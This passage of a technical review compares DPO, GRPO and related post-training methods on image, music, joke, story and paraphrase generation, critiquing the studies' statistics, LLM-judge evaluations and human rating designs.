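Bhaskar and colleagues also trained the two base models without SFT. On creative writing, GRPO scored between 47.5 and 54.0, while DPO scored between 26.1 and 40.4, close to the untrained models. A base model writes few good replies, so the best of its eight replies may still be poor. Offline DPO can learn only from those first replies, whereas GRPO can sample new ones as the model improves. PPO, which also samples new replies, did well with Llama but made no progress with Qwen, so fresh samples alone do not explain GRPO's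 results.

All these scores come from one LLM judge, and such judges often disagree with people about creative writing. The scores also do not measure whether the stories became more alike.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares a single round of DPO with iterative DPO, which keeps the same loss but collects new pairs between rounds. Its reward model scores replies against written criteria, and its tests include the same creative-writing benchmark. The paper reports that iterative DPO improved on the single round, but the extra rounds also added training, which could explain some of the gain.

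### Images that match their prompts

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO on Janus-Pro. This model generates images token by token, as a language model generates text, so both losses apply with little change. Both methods used the same 5,600 prompts, with four images per prompt. For DPO, the starting model generated all the images before training, and the best and worst images for each prompt formed a pair. For GRPO, the current policy generated each group during training.

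The comparison also matched the two methods on computing time. With HPS, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, DPO took 2.99 hours and GRPO took 2.92 on the same hardware. DPO spent about half of its time generating images and less than a quarter on training.

The training prompts came from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of detailed scenes with several objects. The researchers also tested the models on GenEval, whose short prompts begin with "a photo of", to see whether the improvement carried over. They repeated the comparison with different scorers.

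| Scorer used in training | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
| ImageReward | 55.67 | 49.76 | 77.67 | 79.26 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.91 | 48.01 | 80.03 | 80.99 |
| Fine-tuned reward model | 55.10 | 53.11 | not reported | not reported |
| T2I-CompBench's own metrics | 57.81 | 50.01 | 78.86 | 79.44 |

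DPO led on T2I-CompBench with every scorer, by an average of 5.0 points, while GRPO led on GenEval with every scorer reported, by an average of 1.25 points. The paper gives these leads as 11.53 and 1.14 per cent, but neither figure matches a simple average of the values in its tables.

GRPO led DPO slightly on GenEval overall, but the gaps on individual skills were larger and went both ways. With HPS, GRPO scored 60.62 on drawing the right number of objects, while DPO scored 48.12, below the starting model's 54.37. On giving each object the right colour, DPO scored 70.25 and GRPO 63.00. The simpler approach of generating four images per prompt and keeping the one a scorer rated highest gave an overall GenEval score between 82.14 and 84.49, higher than any trained model in the table. However, it requires generating four images for every one delivered, whereas a trained model needs only one.

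Offline DPO won on the benchmark it trained for, which seems to conflict with the chat results. The length of the runs may be one reason. The chat training went over its prompts dozens of times, so the policy moved far from the one that produced the old samples, while the image training used only four images per prompt. The losses may also have moved the model by different amounts. DPO gained more on the training benchmark and less elsewhere, as one would expect if it had moved the model further toward the same target. Ruling this out would have required comparing models that had moved equally far from the starting point.

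The study tested DPO with fresher samples. After a round of training, the current model generated new images, HPS scored them, and training continued on the new pairs with an updated reference model. One extra round raised DPO's T2I-CompBench score from 53.90 to 55.07, and two more raised it only to 55.28. Tripling the number of prompts instead of adding rounds gave 54.30. On GenEval, DPO rose from 77.31 to 78.16 after two extra rounds, then fell to 77.45 after the third.

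This is weak evidence for fresh samples, because each extra round also adds about three hours of computing. The first round's whole gain came from one of six categories, the relative position of objects, where the score rose from 25.29 to 34.05. The average of the other five fell slightly. The score for relative position had also moved from 25.29 to 36.44 when the researchers changed only the number of images from which they chose each pair, so it may vary a lot between runs.

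GRPO's score on T2I-CompBench rose steadily as it sampled more images, from 50.49 with groups of 4 to 51.99 with groups of 16. DPO's score rose to 55.17 when it chose its pairs from 8 images but fell to 52.85 with 16. Tong and colleagues attribute the fall to bias from excessive sampling. As the number of images grows, the highest-scoring one is more likely to rank first because of a scoring error.

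Both benchmarks test whether an image follows its prompt, not whether it is beautiful. A picture of a red book and a yellow vase can get full marks for colour even if the lighting is dull and the composition clumsy. HPS and ImageReward, used as training scorers, do account for visual appeal, but the benchmarks do not measure how much of it the models learned.

### Image aesthetics

A more recent comparison includes a score for visual appeal. In *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1 dev, a model that turns random noise into an image over several steps. Every method in the following table used HPS as its reward. Diffusion-DPO learned from 20,000 pairs generated by the original model. D3PO, the other DPO method, appears to be online, because the researchers added to it their own technique for drawing fresh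 samples. The other four methods are online variants of GRPO.

| Method | HPS (training reward) | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor | CLIP (match with prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.312 | 1.089 | 5.837 | 0.388 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.318 | 1.177 | 5.967 | 0.393 |
| D3PO | 0.338 | 1.185 | 5.849 | 0.379 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.326 | 1.135 | 5.926 | 0.375 |
| PrefGRPO | 0.346 | 1.172 | 5.953 | 0.378 |
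| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 1.155 | 5.897 | 0.361 |
| MixGRPO | 0.361 | 1.201 | 5.833 | 0.346 |

If D3PO is online, the table has the three kinds of run needed to separate the effect of the loss from that of fresh samples. Fresh samples raised DPO's HPS score from 0.318 to 0.338, and DanceGRPO, which shares its code with the D3PO run, reached 0.353. But Diffusion-DPO, which used fixed pairs, had the highest predicted aesthetic score, with PrefGRPO close behind. The GRPO variants differed from each other on this score about as much as D3PO differed from Diffusion-DPO, so neither the loss nor fresh samples had a consistent effect on it.

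Methods with higher HPS scores tended to produce images that matched their prompts less well. MixGRPO had the highest HPS score and the lowest CLIP score, while Diffusion-DPO had the lowest HPS score and the highest CLIP score. The methods may therefore differ mainly in how strongly they optimised for HPS. Stopping each run at the same HPS score would make the comparison fairer.

Tan and colleagues also identify a difference unrelated to the age of the samples. DanceGRPO starts every image in a group from the same noise, which largely determines the layout. The images then differ mainly in small details, so GRPO learns which details score well but little about composition. A group of poems that shared a first stanza would have the same limitation. Fresh samples are useful only if they differ in the qualities the developer wants to improve.

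### Songs

The evidence from music comes mostly from automatic scores. *JAM* (2025), which describes a song generator, reports that several scores for audio quality and musicality rose over successive rounds of DPO. Every round used the same loss function, but each again brought more training as well as new songs.

In *Towards Hallucination-Free Music*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with PPO and GRPO on a song generator that sometimes sang the wrong words. DPO trained the model on 25,459 fixed pairs of its own songs, while PPO and GRPO trained it on new songs it generated along the way. By an automatic measure, 81 per cent of the songs had accurate lyrics after DPO, compared with 43 per cent before training and between 70 and 76 per cent after PPO and GRPO.

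Ten professional annotators also rated 20 songs from each model. Their average rating for overall quality hardly changed, from 3.04 before training to 3.02 with DPO and 2.97 with either PPO or GRPO. Their average rating for lyric accuracy rose from 2.61 to 2.85 with DPO but fell to 2.18 with GRPO, even though the automatic measure had improved.

The algorithms also differed in where their scores came from. Zhang and colleagues built the DPO pairs by transcribing each song and counting its errors, while PPO and GRPO relied on a reward model that predicted the error rate. They had expected the online methods to do better, and they blame the reward, because one number for a two-minute song does not show which words were wrong. The DPO labels had the same limitation, so the reward model's errors may also have contributed.

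## Joke writing before human judges

Ajayi and Mitra compared DPO with a group-relative method on joke writing, then asked people to judge some of the results. In their experiment, HumorGen, both methods learned from the same pool of jokes, which a single LLM judge had rated.

### Three models from one pool of jokes

The pool covered 1,200 prompts from the SemEval humour competition, some of them news headlines and others pairs of words that the joke had to include. Two larger language models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen2.5-32B, wrote 24 jokes for each prompt, four in the voice of each of six comic characters. The Neurotic, for example, overthinks everything, and the Wordsmith makes puns. Llama-3.3-70B then compared jokes about the same prompt in pairs, and Ajayi and Mitra used the results to calculate an Elo rating for each joke.

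They used these ratings to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways.

| Model | Jokes used for each prompt | Training data | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The ten highest rated, with equal weight | 12,000 jokes | 3 |
| DPO | Five pairs, each with one joke from the top five and one from the bottom five | 6,000 pairs | Up to 5 |
| O-GRPO (offline GRPO) | All 24, weighted by rating | 28,789 jokes | Up to 5 |

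DPO and O-GRPO both started from the SFT model. The SFT data included the top ten jokes, and the chosen jokes in the DPO pairs came from the top five, so the new information in the pairs was which jokes to avoid.

Much of that information concerned style. The Neurotic wrote 27.5 per cent of the chosen jokes and 5.5 per cent of the rejected ones, while the Wordsmith wrote 5.0 per cent of the chosen and 31.1 per cent of the rejected. A model that learned well from these pairs would make fewer puns, whether or not human readers like puns.

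### Ratings from two LLM judges

Ajayi and Mitra tested the models on 400 new prompts of eight kinds, such as "My printer hates me" and "A vampire is working in HR". Fifteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote one joke per prompt. Llama-3.3-70B compared every pair of jokes for the same prompt, 42,000 pairs in all, and Qwen2.5-72B served as a second judge.

| Model | Rating, Llama judge | Rating, Qwen judge |
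|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1128 | 1132 |
| DPO | 1124 | 1138 |
| O-GRPO | 1071 | 1080 |

Each rating is based on 5,600 comparisons, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 10 points either way. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra tested the same SFT model on these prompts with 3,200 comparisons and reported an interval of 1084 to 1110, or about 13 points either way. The true uncertainty is larger, because a model's 5,600 comparisons involve only 400 of its jokes, and a second training run might have produced a somewhat different model.

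SFT and DPO differ by 4 points under one judge and 6 under the other, in opposite directions, so the test found no difference between them. O-GRPO is 52 to 58 points below the other two, so each would win about 58 per cent of comparisons with it. An earlier version of the paper, which tested the models on competition headlines, also ranked O-GRPO last, with 1084 for SFT, 1080 for DPO and 1035 for O-GRPO.

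Ajayi and Mitra conclude that carefully selecting training data matters more for humour than the alignment algorithm or model size. Their ratings do show that data can make a large difference. In the earlier version, the three trained models scored 427 to 476 points above the original Qwen model. When the researchers trained the SFT model further on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, its rating fell from 1084 to 653. Changing the algorithm moved the rating by less than 60 points.

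However, the run may not have been a fair test of DPO. Its best loss on held-out pairs was 0.742. A policy identical to its reference model has a loss of 0.693, so if the reference was the SFT model, training made predictions for new pairs slightly worse. The model may have memorised the training pairs without learning a general preference. This would explain why it was rated about the same as the SFT model, but better preference data or different settings might still have helped.

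### Why O-GRPO is not GRPO

O-GRPO takes only the advantage formula from GRPO, which it applies to the ratings of the 24 jokes for each prompt. It then turns the advantages A₁ to A₂₄ into weights that add up to 1:

w_i = exp(A_i) / (exp(A₁) + … + exp(A₂₄))

The loss for the prompt is

−Σ_i w_i log π(y_i|x)

This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with unequal loss weights. The policy generates no jokes during training, so there are no new ones to score, and the loss contains no probability ratio to clip.

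GRPO and O-GRPO also treat bad jokes differently. Suppose one joke has an advantage of +1.7 and another −1.7. GRPO would raise the probability of the first and lower that of the second. In O-GRPO both weights are positive, because an exponential is never negative, so raising the probability of either joke reduces the loss. The better joke has about 30 times the weight of the worse one. The worse joke can lose probability, but only because other jokes gain it.

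A model that fit the loss exactly would generate each joke with a probability equal to its weight. This is the best policy for the objective that DPO and GRPO share, with the 24 teacher-written jokes as the reference distribution. O-GRPO therefore pulls the model towards the whole original pool, including the jokes that SFT left out. Ordinary GRPO instead compares jokes written by the model being trained.

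Ajayi and Mitra used fixed ratings because scoring fresh jokes in pairs throughout training would have taken too many judgements. A complete comparison of 24 jokes takes 276 judgements for a single prompt. Asking the judge for one mark per joke would take only 24, but their tests in *HumorRank* show why this might not work. When Llama-3.3-70B marked jokes on four aspects of humour, 88.5 per cent of the jokes received the same total, 70 out of 100. On 30.8 per cent of headlines, every joke had the same total, which would leave GRPO with no advantages to learn from.

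### Possible reasons for the lower rating

Ajayi and Mitra attribute O-GRPO's weaker result to a skewed distribution of advantages. The median advantage was −0.479, which they take to mean that a few highly rated jokes raised the average and left most others below it. They think much of the training therefore went to suppressing weak jokes instead of reinforcing strong ones.

This explanation does not fit the loss, which has no negative weights and so does not directly suppress any joke. It also does not fit the advantages, only 50.5 per cent of which were negative. The median of such a balanced set can still be well below zero if there is a gap in the values around zero and the median falls on the gap's lower edge.

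The paper's ratings for one headline suggest how such a gap could arise. The top three jokes are rated about 1053, the fourth 1019, the 21st 981 and the bottom three about 947. The paper describes a complete tournament, in which each joke would be compared with the 23 others and the ratings should spread out more smoothly. The published ratings look more like the result of three comparisons per joke. If winners were matched with winners and losers with losers, 3 of the 24 jokes would win all three comparisons, 9 would win two, 9 would win one and 3 would win none.

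If each joke had only three comparisons, the ratings were noisy. An average joke would win all three against equally good jokes 12.5 per cent of the time. The judge's choices were not random, since the Neurotic's jokes won 63.4 per cent of their comparisons and the Wordsmith's only 34.9 per cent. But many jokes could have been ranked too high or too low, which may also have contributed to DPO's poor loss on new pairs.

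O-GRPO's rating may instead be due to training on the 14 lower-ranked jokes per prompt that SFT had excluded. If the printed ratings are typical, those jokes had about 24 per cent of the total weight. The model started from a policy trained only on the top ten jokes, then spent up to five passes training partly on jokes that the judge had ranked lower.

That can't be the whole explanation, because O-GRPO also gave the top three jokes about 45 per cent of the weight, compared with 30 per cent in SFT. On the same assumptions, the weighted average rating of O-GRPO's training jokes was about 28 points above the pool average, almost exactly the same as for SFT. The weaker jokes would have had to do more harm than the extra weight on the best ones did good. Another possibility is that additional passes over the same 1,200 prompts made the model repeat its training data too closely. Training the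 SFT model for just as long on only the top ten jokes would help to separate these explanations.

Ajayi and Mitra also describe rank-based advantages. The best joke gets +1, the worst gets −1 and the rest are evenly spaced, so half the advantages are positive and half negative. This removes any skew, but with the same weighting formula every weight would still be positive, and the 14 lower-ranked jokes would have 34 per cent of the total instead of 24. If those jokes caused the problem, ranking would make it worse. The researchers had preferred the original ratings because ranks discard how much better one joke is than another. They also tried limiting the ratings of the top two jokes, which left the median unchanged, as one would expect if the top three were already almost level.

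### Five pairs for DPO against O-GRPO

Three raters each compared the same 60 pairs of jokes without knowing which model had written each joke. The raters were master's students in computer science or artificial intelligence. Ajayi and Mitra chose them from 12 candidates, partly because their ratings on a trial set had agreed with those of others.

The 60 pairs covered 12 questions, five for each. Five pairs compared DPO with O-GRPO, five compared SFT with DPO, and five compared SFT with O-GRPO. The paper reports agreement over all 60 pairs but not the votes for each question, so it does not show whether people preferred the DPO jokes or the O-GRPO jokes.

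Five pairs could not have settled the matter anyway. A sign test calculates how often tossing a coin would give a result at least as one-sided as the one observed. The most one-sided result possible is 5–0, and the chance of a 5–0 result in either direction is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so no outcome could have been statistically significant. Counting all 15 votes separately would not solve the problem, because three people voting on the same two jokes do not provide three independent tests of the models.

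All three raters chose the same joke in 19 of the 60 pairs (31.7 per cent). The raters were instructed to vote for the funnier joke, with no mention of ties. Three people choosing at random between two jokes would agree on 25 per cent of pairs, or 15 on average. They would agree on 19 or more about 15 per cent of the time, so this result is weak evidence of shared taste. If ties were in fact allowed, raters choosing at random among the three options would be unanimous in only 11 per cent of pairs.

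The Llama judge chose the same joke as the majority of raters in 35 of the 60 pairs, or 58.3 per cent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 12 per cent of the time, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 46 to 70 per cent, though an earlier version of the paper called the result "well above chance". The judge matched 52.4 per cent of individual votes. The pairs were deliberately difficult, with two good jokes in each, so the judge might agree with people more often when one joke is clearly bad.

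### A misleading measure of agreement

The paper also reports a Krippendorff's α of 0.41 for the three raters and the judge together. An α of 0 normally means chance agreement, so 0.41 suggests moderate agreement. Agreement among the three raters appears much lower when estimated from the number of unanimous pairs. All three raters agreed on 19 pairs, while on each of the other 41 only one of the three pairings of raters agreed. Two raters therefore agreed 54.4 per cent of the time on average, which gives an α of only about 0.09 for a choice between two options.

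The method in *HumorRank* offers a likely explanation. For that paper's human study, Ajayi and Mitra recorded each vote as the name of the model that wrote the winning joke. The study covered nine models, but each pair offered a choice between only two. Krippendorff's α estimates chance agreement from how common each label is in the whole study. With nine equally common labels, it expects two random votes to differ 8/9 of the time. When people choose between two jokes by tossing a coin, they differ only half the time, so the formula gives

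1 − (1/2) / (8/9) = 0.44

The human raters in *HumorRank* had α values between 0.33 and 0.45, about what coin tosses would produce. But the study let raters declare ties, and frequent ties would lower the α expected by chance, so the raters may have agreed somewhat more than this comparison suggests.

Ajayi and Mitra also found no significant difference between the Llama judge's agreement with two of the raters and those raters' agreement with each other. Both levels of agreement could still be close to chance. A study of 90 pairs can easily miss a moderate difference, so the result does not establish that the judge is as reliable as a person.

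### How many judgements a comparison needs

A researcher can calculate in advance how many judgements a comparison needs. Let p be the true rate at which readers prefer one model's jokes. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 0.05 threshold, the required number is approximately

n = [ (0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

| True win rate | Independent judgements needed |
|---|---|
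| 70% | 50 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 58% | 300 |
| 55% | 800 |
| 50.6% | 50,000 |

The 58 per cent row corresponds to the gap between DPO and O-GRPO in the LLM judges' ratings, and the last row corresponds to the 4-point gap between SFT and DPO under the Llama judge. Halving the distance from 50 per cent roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed. Even if all 60 pairs in the human study had compared DPO with O-GRPO, the study would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if readers preferred one model about 68 per cent of the time.

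These figures apply only if each judgement is of a new pair of jokes. Showing five pairs to 40 people would give 200 votes, but the result would depend heavily on those ten jokes. The competition's English test set has 300 prompts. If each model wrote one joke for every prompt and a different reader judged each pair, the study would be just large enough to detect a 58 per cent win rate. Votes for a tie don't count towards the total, so a study that allowed them would need more prompts.

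### One judge in two roles

Llama-3.3-70B both ranked the training jokes and judged the finished models. A model can therefore get a high rating by learning which jokes this judge favours, even if people favour different ones. This probably helped all three HumorGen models against outside models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Llama judge rated 1059, below both SFT and DPO.

The overlap matters less for the comparison between SFT and DPO. Both trained on jokes the judge preferred, but DPO also trained on those it rejected, so DPO had more opportunity to learn the judge's preferences. DPO still scored no better than SFT under that judge, so circular scoring is a less likely explanation for this result than it would have been for a gain.

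The second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was not used to rank the training data and also rated O-GRPO lower, so the gap is less likely to come from a peculiarity of the Llama judge. But the second judge is not entirely separate from the training, because a Qwen model wrote about half the jokes and the trained model is also a Qwen model. The two judges agreed on 82.9 per cent of 25,200 comparisons in *HumorRank*, and using both would not reveal a bias they share, such as one against puns.

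Ajayi and Mitra tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as alternative judges in a small trial on five headlines. Each model chose its own jokes in 87.5 per cent of comparisons, and the researchers rejected both. The evidence of bias is stronger for Gemini. On the full set of competition headlines, the Llama judge chose GPT-5's jokes 84 per cent of the time but Gemini's 62.6 per cent, so GPT-5's choices of its own jokes may largely have reflected their quality.

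### Other evidence from the competition

*HumorRank* doesn't test DPO or GRPO, because its only HumorGen entry is the SFT model. It also isn't independent, since it has the same researchers and the same two judges as the HumorGen study. It does confirm that the SFT model rates highly with these judges on a second set of prompts. On the competition headlines, the Llama judge ranked it fourth of nine models and the Qwen judge ranked it third. The Qwen judge marked the SFT model's jokes as overexplained in 49.5 per cent of their losses, a much higher rate than for the other models.

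The system that won the competition's English and Chinese tasks used neither DPO nor GRPO. Tikhonov and Ivanov had Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 generate 50 jokes for each prompt. They removed near-duplicates and jokes that broke the rules, then used a small model trained on human comparisons to choose a winner. That model compared jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline.

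They also asked an LLM judge which of two jokes was better, without giving it a list of features. It matched human choices only 41, 32 and 37 per cent of the time on three datasets. Guessing should give about 50 per cent, so the test may have counted ties or unusable answers as errors. Adding the features and training on human comparisons raised accuracy to between 64 and 83 per cent. A DPO or GRPO run would have learned from much worse labels with the plain judge than with the trained selector.

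Another entry, *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), guides a language model through several steps with written instructions, such as to reuse a word or two from the headline, avoid semicolons and make fun of harmless objects instead of people. Like the winning system, it uses neither DPO nor GRPO, so neither entry shows which method would train a better joke writer.

The competition shows how small the differences between systems can be when people vote. Tikhonov and Ivanov's winning English system had an Elo rating of 1041 (95 per cent interval 1009 to 1064), which means it would win about 56 per cent of comparisons with a system rated 1000. Two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same jokes, could easily differ by less than that, and telling them apart would take more than 500 human judgements.

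## Human judgements where only one method was trained

In the joke and song experiments, people compared the outputs of both methods directly, but they judged only five pairs of jokes from DPO and O-GRPO and 20 songs from each music model. Other researchers have trained a writing model with only DPO or only GRPO, then asked people to compare it with a baseline, such as the same model before training. Some of these studies collected hundreds of judgements.

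### What a win over a baseline can show

If readers prefer a model's stories after DPO, and nothing else has changed, then DPO improved the model for those readers. Training two copies of a model with GRPO, each with a different reward model, can show which reward model leads to writing that readers prefer. Neither experiment shows whether DPO would have beaten GRPO, and combining win rates from separate studies does not show it either.

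Suppose readers prefer a GRPO model to the baseline on 80 of 100 prompts, and a DPO model to the same baseline on 70. These results suggest that GRPO is better but don't establish it, because the following rankings would produce the same results.

| Number of prompts | Readers' ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 60 | DPO, GRPO, baseline |
| 20 | GRPO, baseline, DPO |
| 10 | DPO, baseline, GRPO |
| 10 | Baseline, GRPO, DPO |

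GRPO beats the baseline on 80 of the 100 prompts and DPO beats it on 70. In a direct comparison, however, DPO would beat GRPO on 70 prompts. The Bradley–Terry model would have predicted a 63 per cent win rate for GRPO from the baseline results, because it gives each method a single score and does not account for how results vary between prompts.

This example is generous, since it uses the same baseline, prompts and readers for both methods. Real studies differ in all three.

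### GRPO with a story reward model

In *Rewarding Creativity*, researchers at Alibaba trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue stories. Each prompt gives the background, the characters and an outline of what should happen next. They trained the model first with SFT on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, then with GRPO, using a reasoning reward model called GenRM.

GenRM only compares stories in pairs, so the researchers score each group by choosing one story at random as a reference and comparing the others with it. A story gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it loses. A group of eight therefore needs seven comparisons instead of 28, but the scores are coarse. If the reference is the worst story, the other seven all get +1.

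The researchers also weight the rewards by the model's confidence as it wrote. A winning story gets a weight of 1.5 if the model's confidence was low and 0.5 if it was high. A losing story gets a weight of 1 if confidence was low and 1.5 if it was high. This should favour less predictable text.

Human readers then compared the full system's stories with those of several other models, using 300 new prompts for the main comparisons.

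| Full system compared with | Won | Tied | Lost | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% | All of the GRPO training |
| GRPO with a scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% | Reward model and weighting |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% | Almost everything |
| Full system with a scalar reward model | 62.7% | not reported | not reported | Reward model only |
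| Full system without the weighting | 58.9% | not reported | not reported | Weighting only |

The 62.7 per cent figure isolates the effect of the reward model, because both versions used GRPO with the same weighting. If each comparison rests on 300 independent judgements, the sampling error is 5 or 6 points either way, so the difference readers noticed is unlikely to be due to chance.

The scalar reward model was a weak baseline, though. On 500 pairs of stories, it agreed with professional screenwriters 54.1 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, while GenRM agreed 68.3 per cent of the time. If both made their errors at random, GenRM would keep 37 per cent of the signal from perfect labels and the scalar model 8 per cent. The result shows that training with a fairly good reward model produces better stories than training with a poor one, but not that GenRM's written reasoning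 caused the difference.

The 72.4 per cent win over the SFT model has a similar limitation. Since GenRM chooses between two stories, it could also have labelled pairs for DPO. The researchers did not try this, so DPO might have achieved some or all of the gain with the same scorer.

It is also unclear whose taste these results reflect. The researchers do not report how many people judged the finished stories or what their backgrounds were. In the main text, they say that screenwriters labelled over 4,000 pairs to train the reward model, but in an appendix they attribute the training labels to language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

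### GRPO for planning a chapter

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) used published novels to train without a judge. The model trained with GRPO receives the previous chapter, a synopsis of the next one, character descriptions and plot summaries, and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then writes the next chapter from that plan.

The reward depends on how much the plan helps the frozen model predict the chapter that the human author wrote. Gurung and Lapata measure this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. A plan gets a reward of 0 if it improves perplexity by less than 0.05 per cent, 0.5 from 0.05 per cent, 0.9 from 1 per cent, and 1 from 2 per cent. For example, a plan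 that lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.7 improves it by 1.5 per cent and gets a reward of 0.9.

The model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books. The human test used five chapters from each of four other books, giving 20 comparisons between any two models. The judges worked in creative writing and were recruited through the site Prolific. One person judged each pair, with the versions labelled "Continuation A" and "Continuation B", and took about half an hour.

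The next table gives wins and losses, excluding ties. The counts follow from the percentages that Gurung and Lapata report with and without ties.

| Quality judged | Trained planner against no plan | Trained against untrained planner | Untrained planner against no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 9–8 | 10–6 | 13–5 |
| Characters | 7–8 | 8–5 | 11–5 |
| Creativity | 13–3 | 12–5 | 8–6 |
| Development | 9–8 | 10–5 | 11–5 |
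| Language | 12–3 | 10–7 | 8–4 |
| Overall preference | 13–4 | 11–6 | 12–6 |

The middle column isolates the effect of GRPO, because both models plan before writing. The trained planner leads on every quality, but none of the leads is statistically significant on its own. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 11–6 about a third of the time. The 13–4 result against the model without a plan is stronger evidence, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 5 per cent of the time, but it combines the benefits of planning and training.

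The plot scores show how chaining can fail. The untrained planner beat the model without a plan 13–5, and the trained planner beat the untrained one 10–6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these odds multiply (13/5 × 10/6 is about 4.3), which predicts that the trained planner would beat the model without a plan 81 per cent of the time. In the direct comparison it won 9–8, or 53 per cent. With so few judgements, chance could explain the gap. Each link in a chain adds its own sampling error, so an indirect estimate is less certain than a direct comparison of the same size.

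The trained planner had its largest win, 18–2, against a model trained on the books with SFT. That baseline was faulty, as its chapters often degenerated into repetition and it lost 17–3 to the original model without a plan. The planner's 90 per cent win rate therefore does not show that it improved on its starting point more than the Alibaba system did with its 72.4 per cent.

Agreement between judges was low. Gurung and Lapata had three people judge each of 20 pairs from the two untrained models. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 again means chance agreement, was 0.21 for overall preference, 0.22 for creativity and 0.06 for language. Gurung and Lapata expected these pairs to be especially hard to tell apart, so agreement may have been higher in the other comparisons.

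The improvement in perplexity, on which the reward was based, had a correlation of 0.33 with the judges' preferences across 60 comparisons. After GRPO, the planner also reused much more of the wording in the story information it was given, which may explain why the reward rose. The share of three-word sequences in the plans that did not appear in that information fell from 61 to 30 per cent. In the finished chapters, this share hardly changed.

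The benefit was smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model. The trained planner beat the model without a plan only 9–8 overall and lost 5–8 to the untrained planner on creativity. In early trials with both model sizes, judges almost always preferred the human author's chapter to the model's.

DPO could have used the same reward by pairing the best and worst of the planner's 16 plans for each chapter. Gurung and Lapata expected online training to work better, but they did not compare it with offline DPO. They reasoned that there would be few good plans to learn from at the start, because the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's plans made the real chapter 0.06 per cent harder to predict on average.

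### DPO on human-ranked paraphrases

Luebbers (2025, *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation*) trained a model with DPO directly on human preferences. The task is to rewrite a sentence using one specified kind of change, such as replacing a word with a synonym or altering the word order. This is less creative than writing a story, and a rewrite can partly be judged as right or wrong, since it may alter the meaning or make the wrong kind of change.

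The SFT model learned from 5,800 paraphrase examples. Luebbers then trained it with DPO using 333 human-ranked examples, with a fifth kept for testing, and made a separate version with IPO. Two students reviewed four paraphrases for each of 260 sentences, one from each of four models. They ranked the correct paraphrases from best to worst and put every incorrect one in last place.

| Model | Correct | Ranked first | Ranked last or incorrect |
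|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 8% | 6% | 91% |
| SFT | 54% | 33% | 45% |
| SFT, then DPO | 57% | 40% | 43% |
| SFT, then IPO | 52% | 34% | 47% |

Luebbers gives the DPO model's share of first places as 40 per cent in the text and results table but 49 per cent in a figure caption. The 40 is almost certainly right, because the model's shares of the four ranks (40, 10, 8 and 43 per cent) add up to about 100 after rounding, whereas 49 would bring the total to 110. The abstract also reports a gain of 7 points over SFT, which matches 40 minus SFT's 33. The gain of 16 in the conclusion seems to come from the 49.

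A 7-point gain on 260 sentences is modest evidence. If the two models' results were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Luebbers reports far smaller probabilities, but they come from tests that cover all four models together, including the untrained one, which nearly always failed.

The comparison changes both the algorithm and the data. Only the DPO and IPO models learned from the human-ranked examples, so some of the improvement may come from seeing more good paraphrases. Another SFT run on only the preferred paraphrases would help separate the two effects.

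The choice of starting model mattered even more. In a preliminary test with the older Llama-2-7B, DPO raised accuracy from 12 to 35 per cent, a gain of 23 points compared with 3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models were trained with DPO, so the larger gain does not indicate a better training method.

Luebbers had planned to include reinforcement learning with a reward model, but dropped it when the reward model's accuracy reached only 49 per cent. GRPO would have had no useful signal from that scorer. DPO could still learn directly from the rankings, although the DPO model's lead was so small that it is unclear how much it learned. The three studies thus used methods suited to their training signals, with GRPO where a scorer could rate new text and DPO where people had already ranked a small set of examples. This is another reason not to use their win rates to compare the algorithms.

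### Writers, students and other readers

The two students who reviewed the paraphrases agreed with each other much more than the creative-writing workers who judged the chapters did. Their kappa was 0.69 on whether a paraphrase was correct, and their Krippendorff's α was 0.63 on the rankings. This does not make them better judges, because much of the ranking depended on correctness, which is fairly clear. Incorrect paraphrases were common and automatically ranked last. There is no comparably clear criterion for ranking two competent chapters.

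Professional experience can affect readers' judgements when texts have flaws that some readers notice more than others. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, trained readers preferred human writing to a prompted model's, but general readers did not. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on authors' books, the trained readers preferred the AI's writing, and general readers' preferences shifted similarly. The researchers attribute this to the model losing habits such as frequent clichés. A training method that removed clichés could therefore improve writers' opinions of the output more than the general public's.

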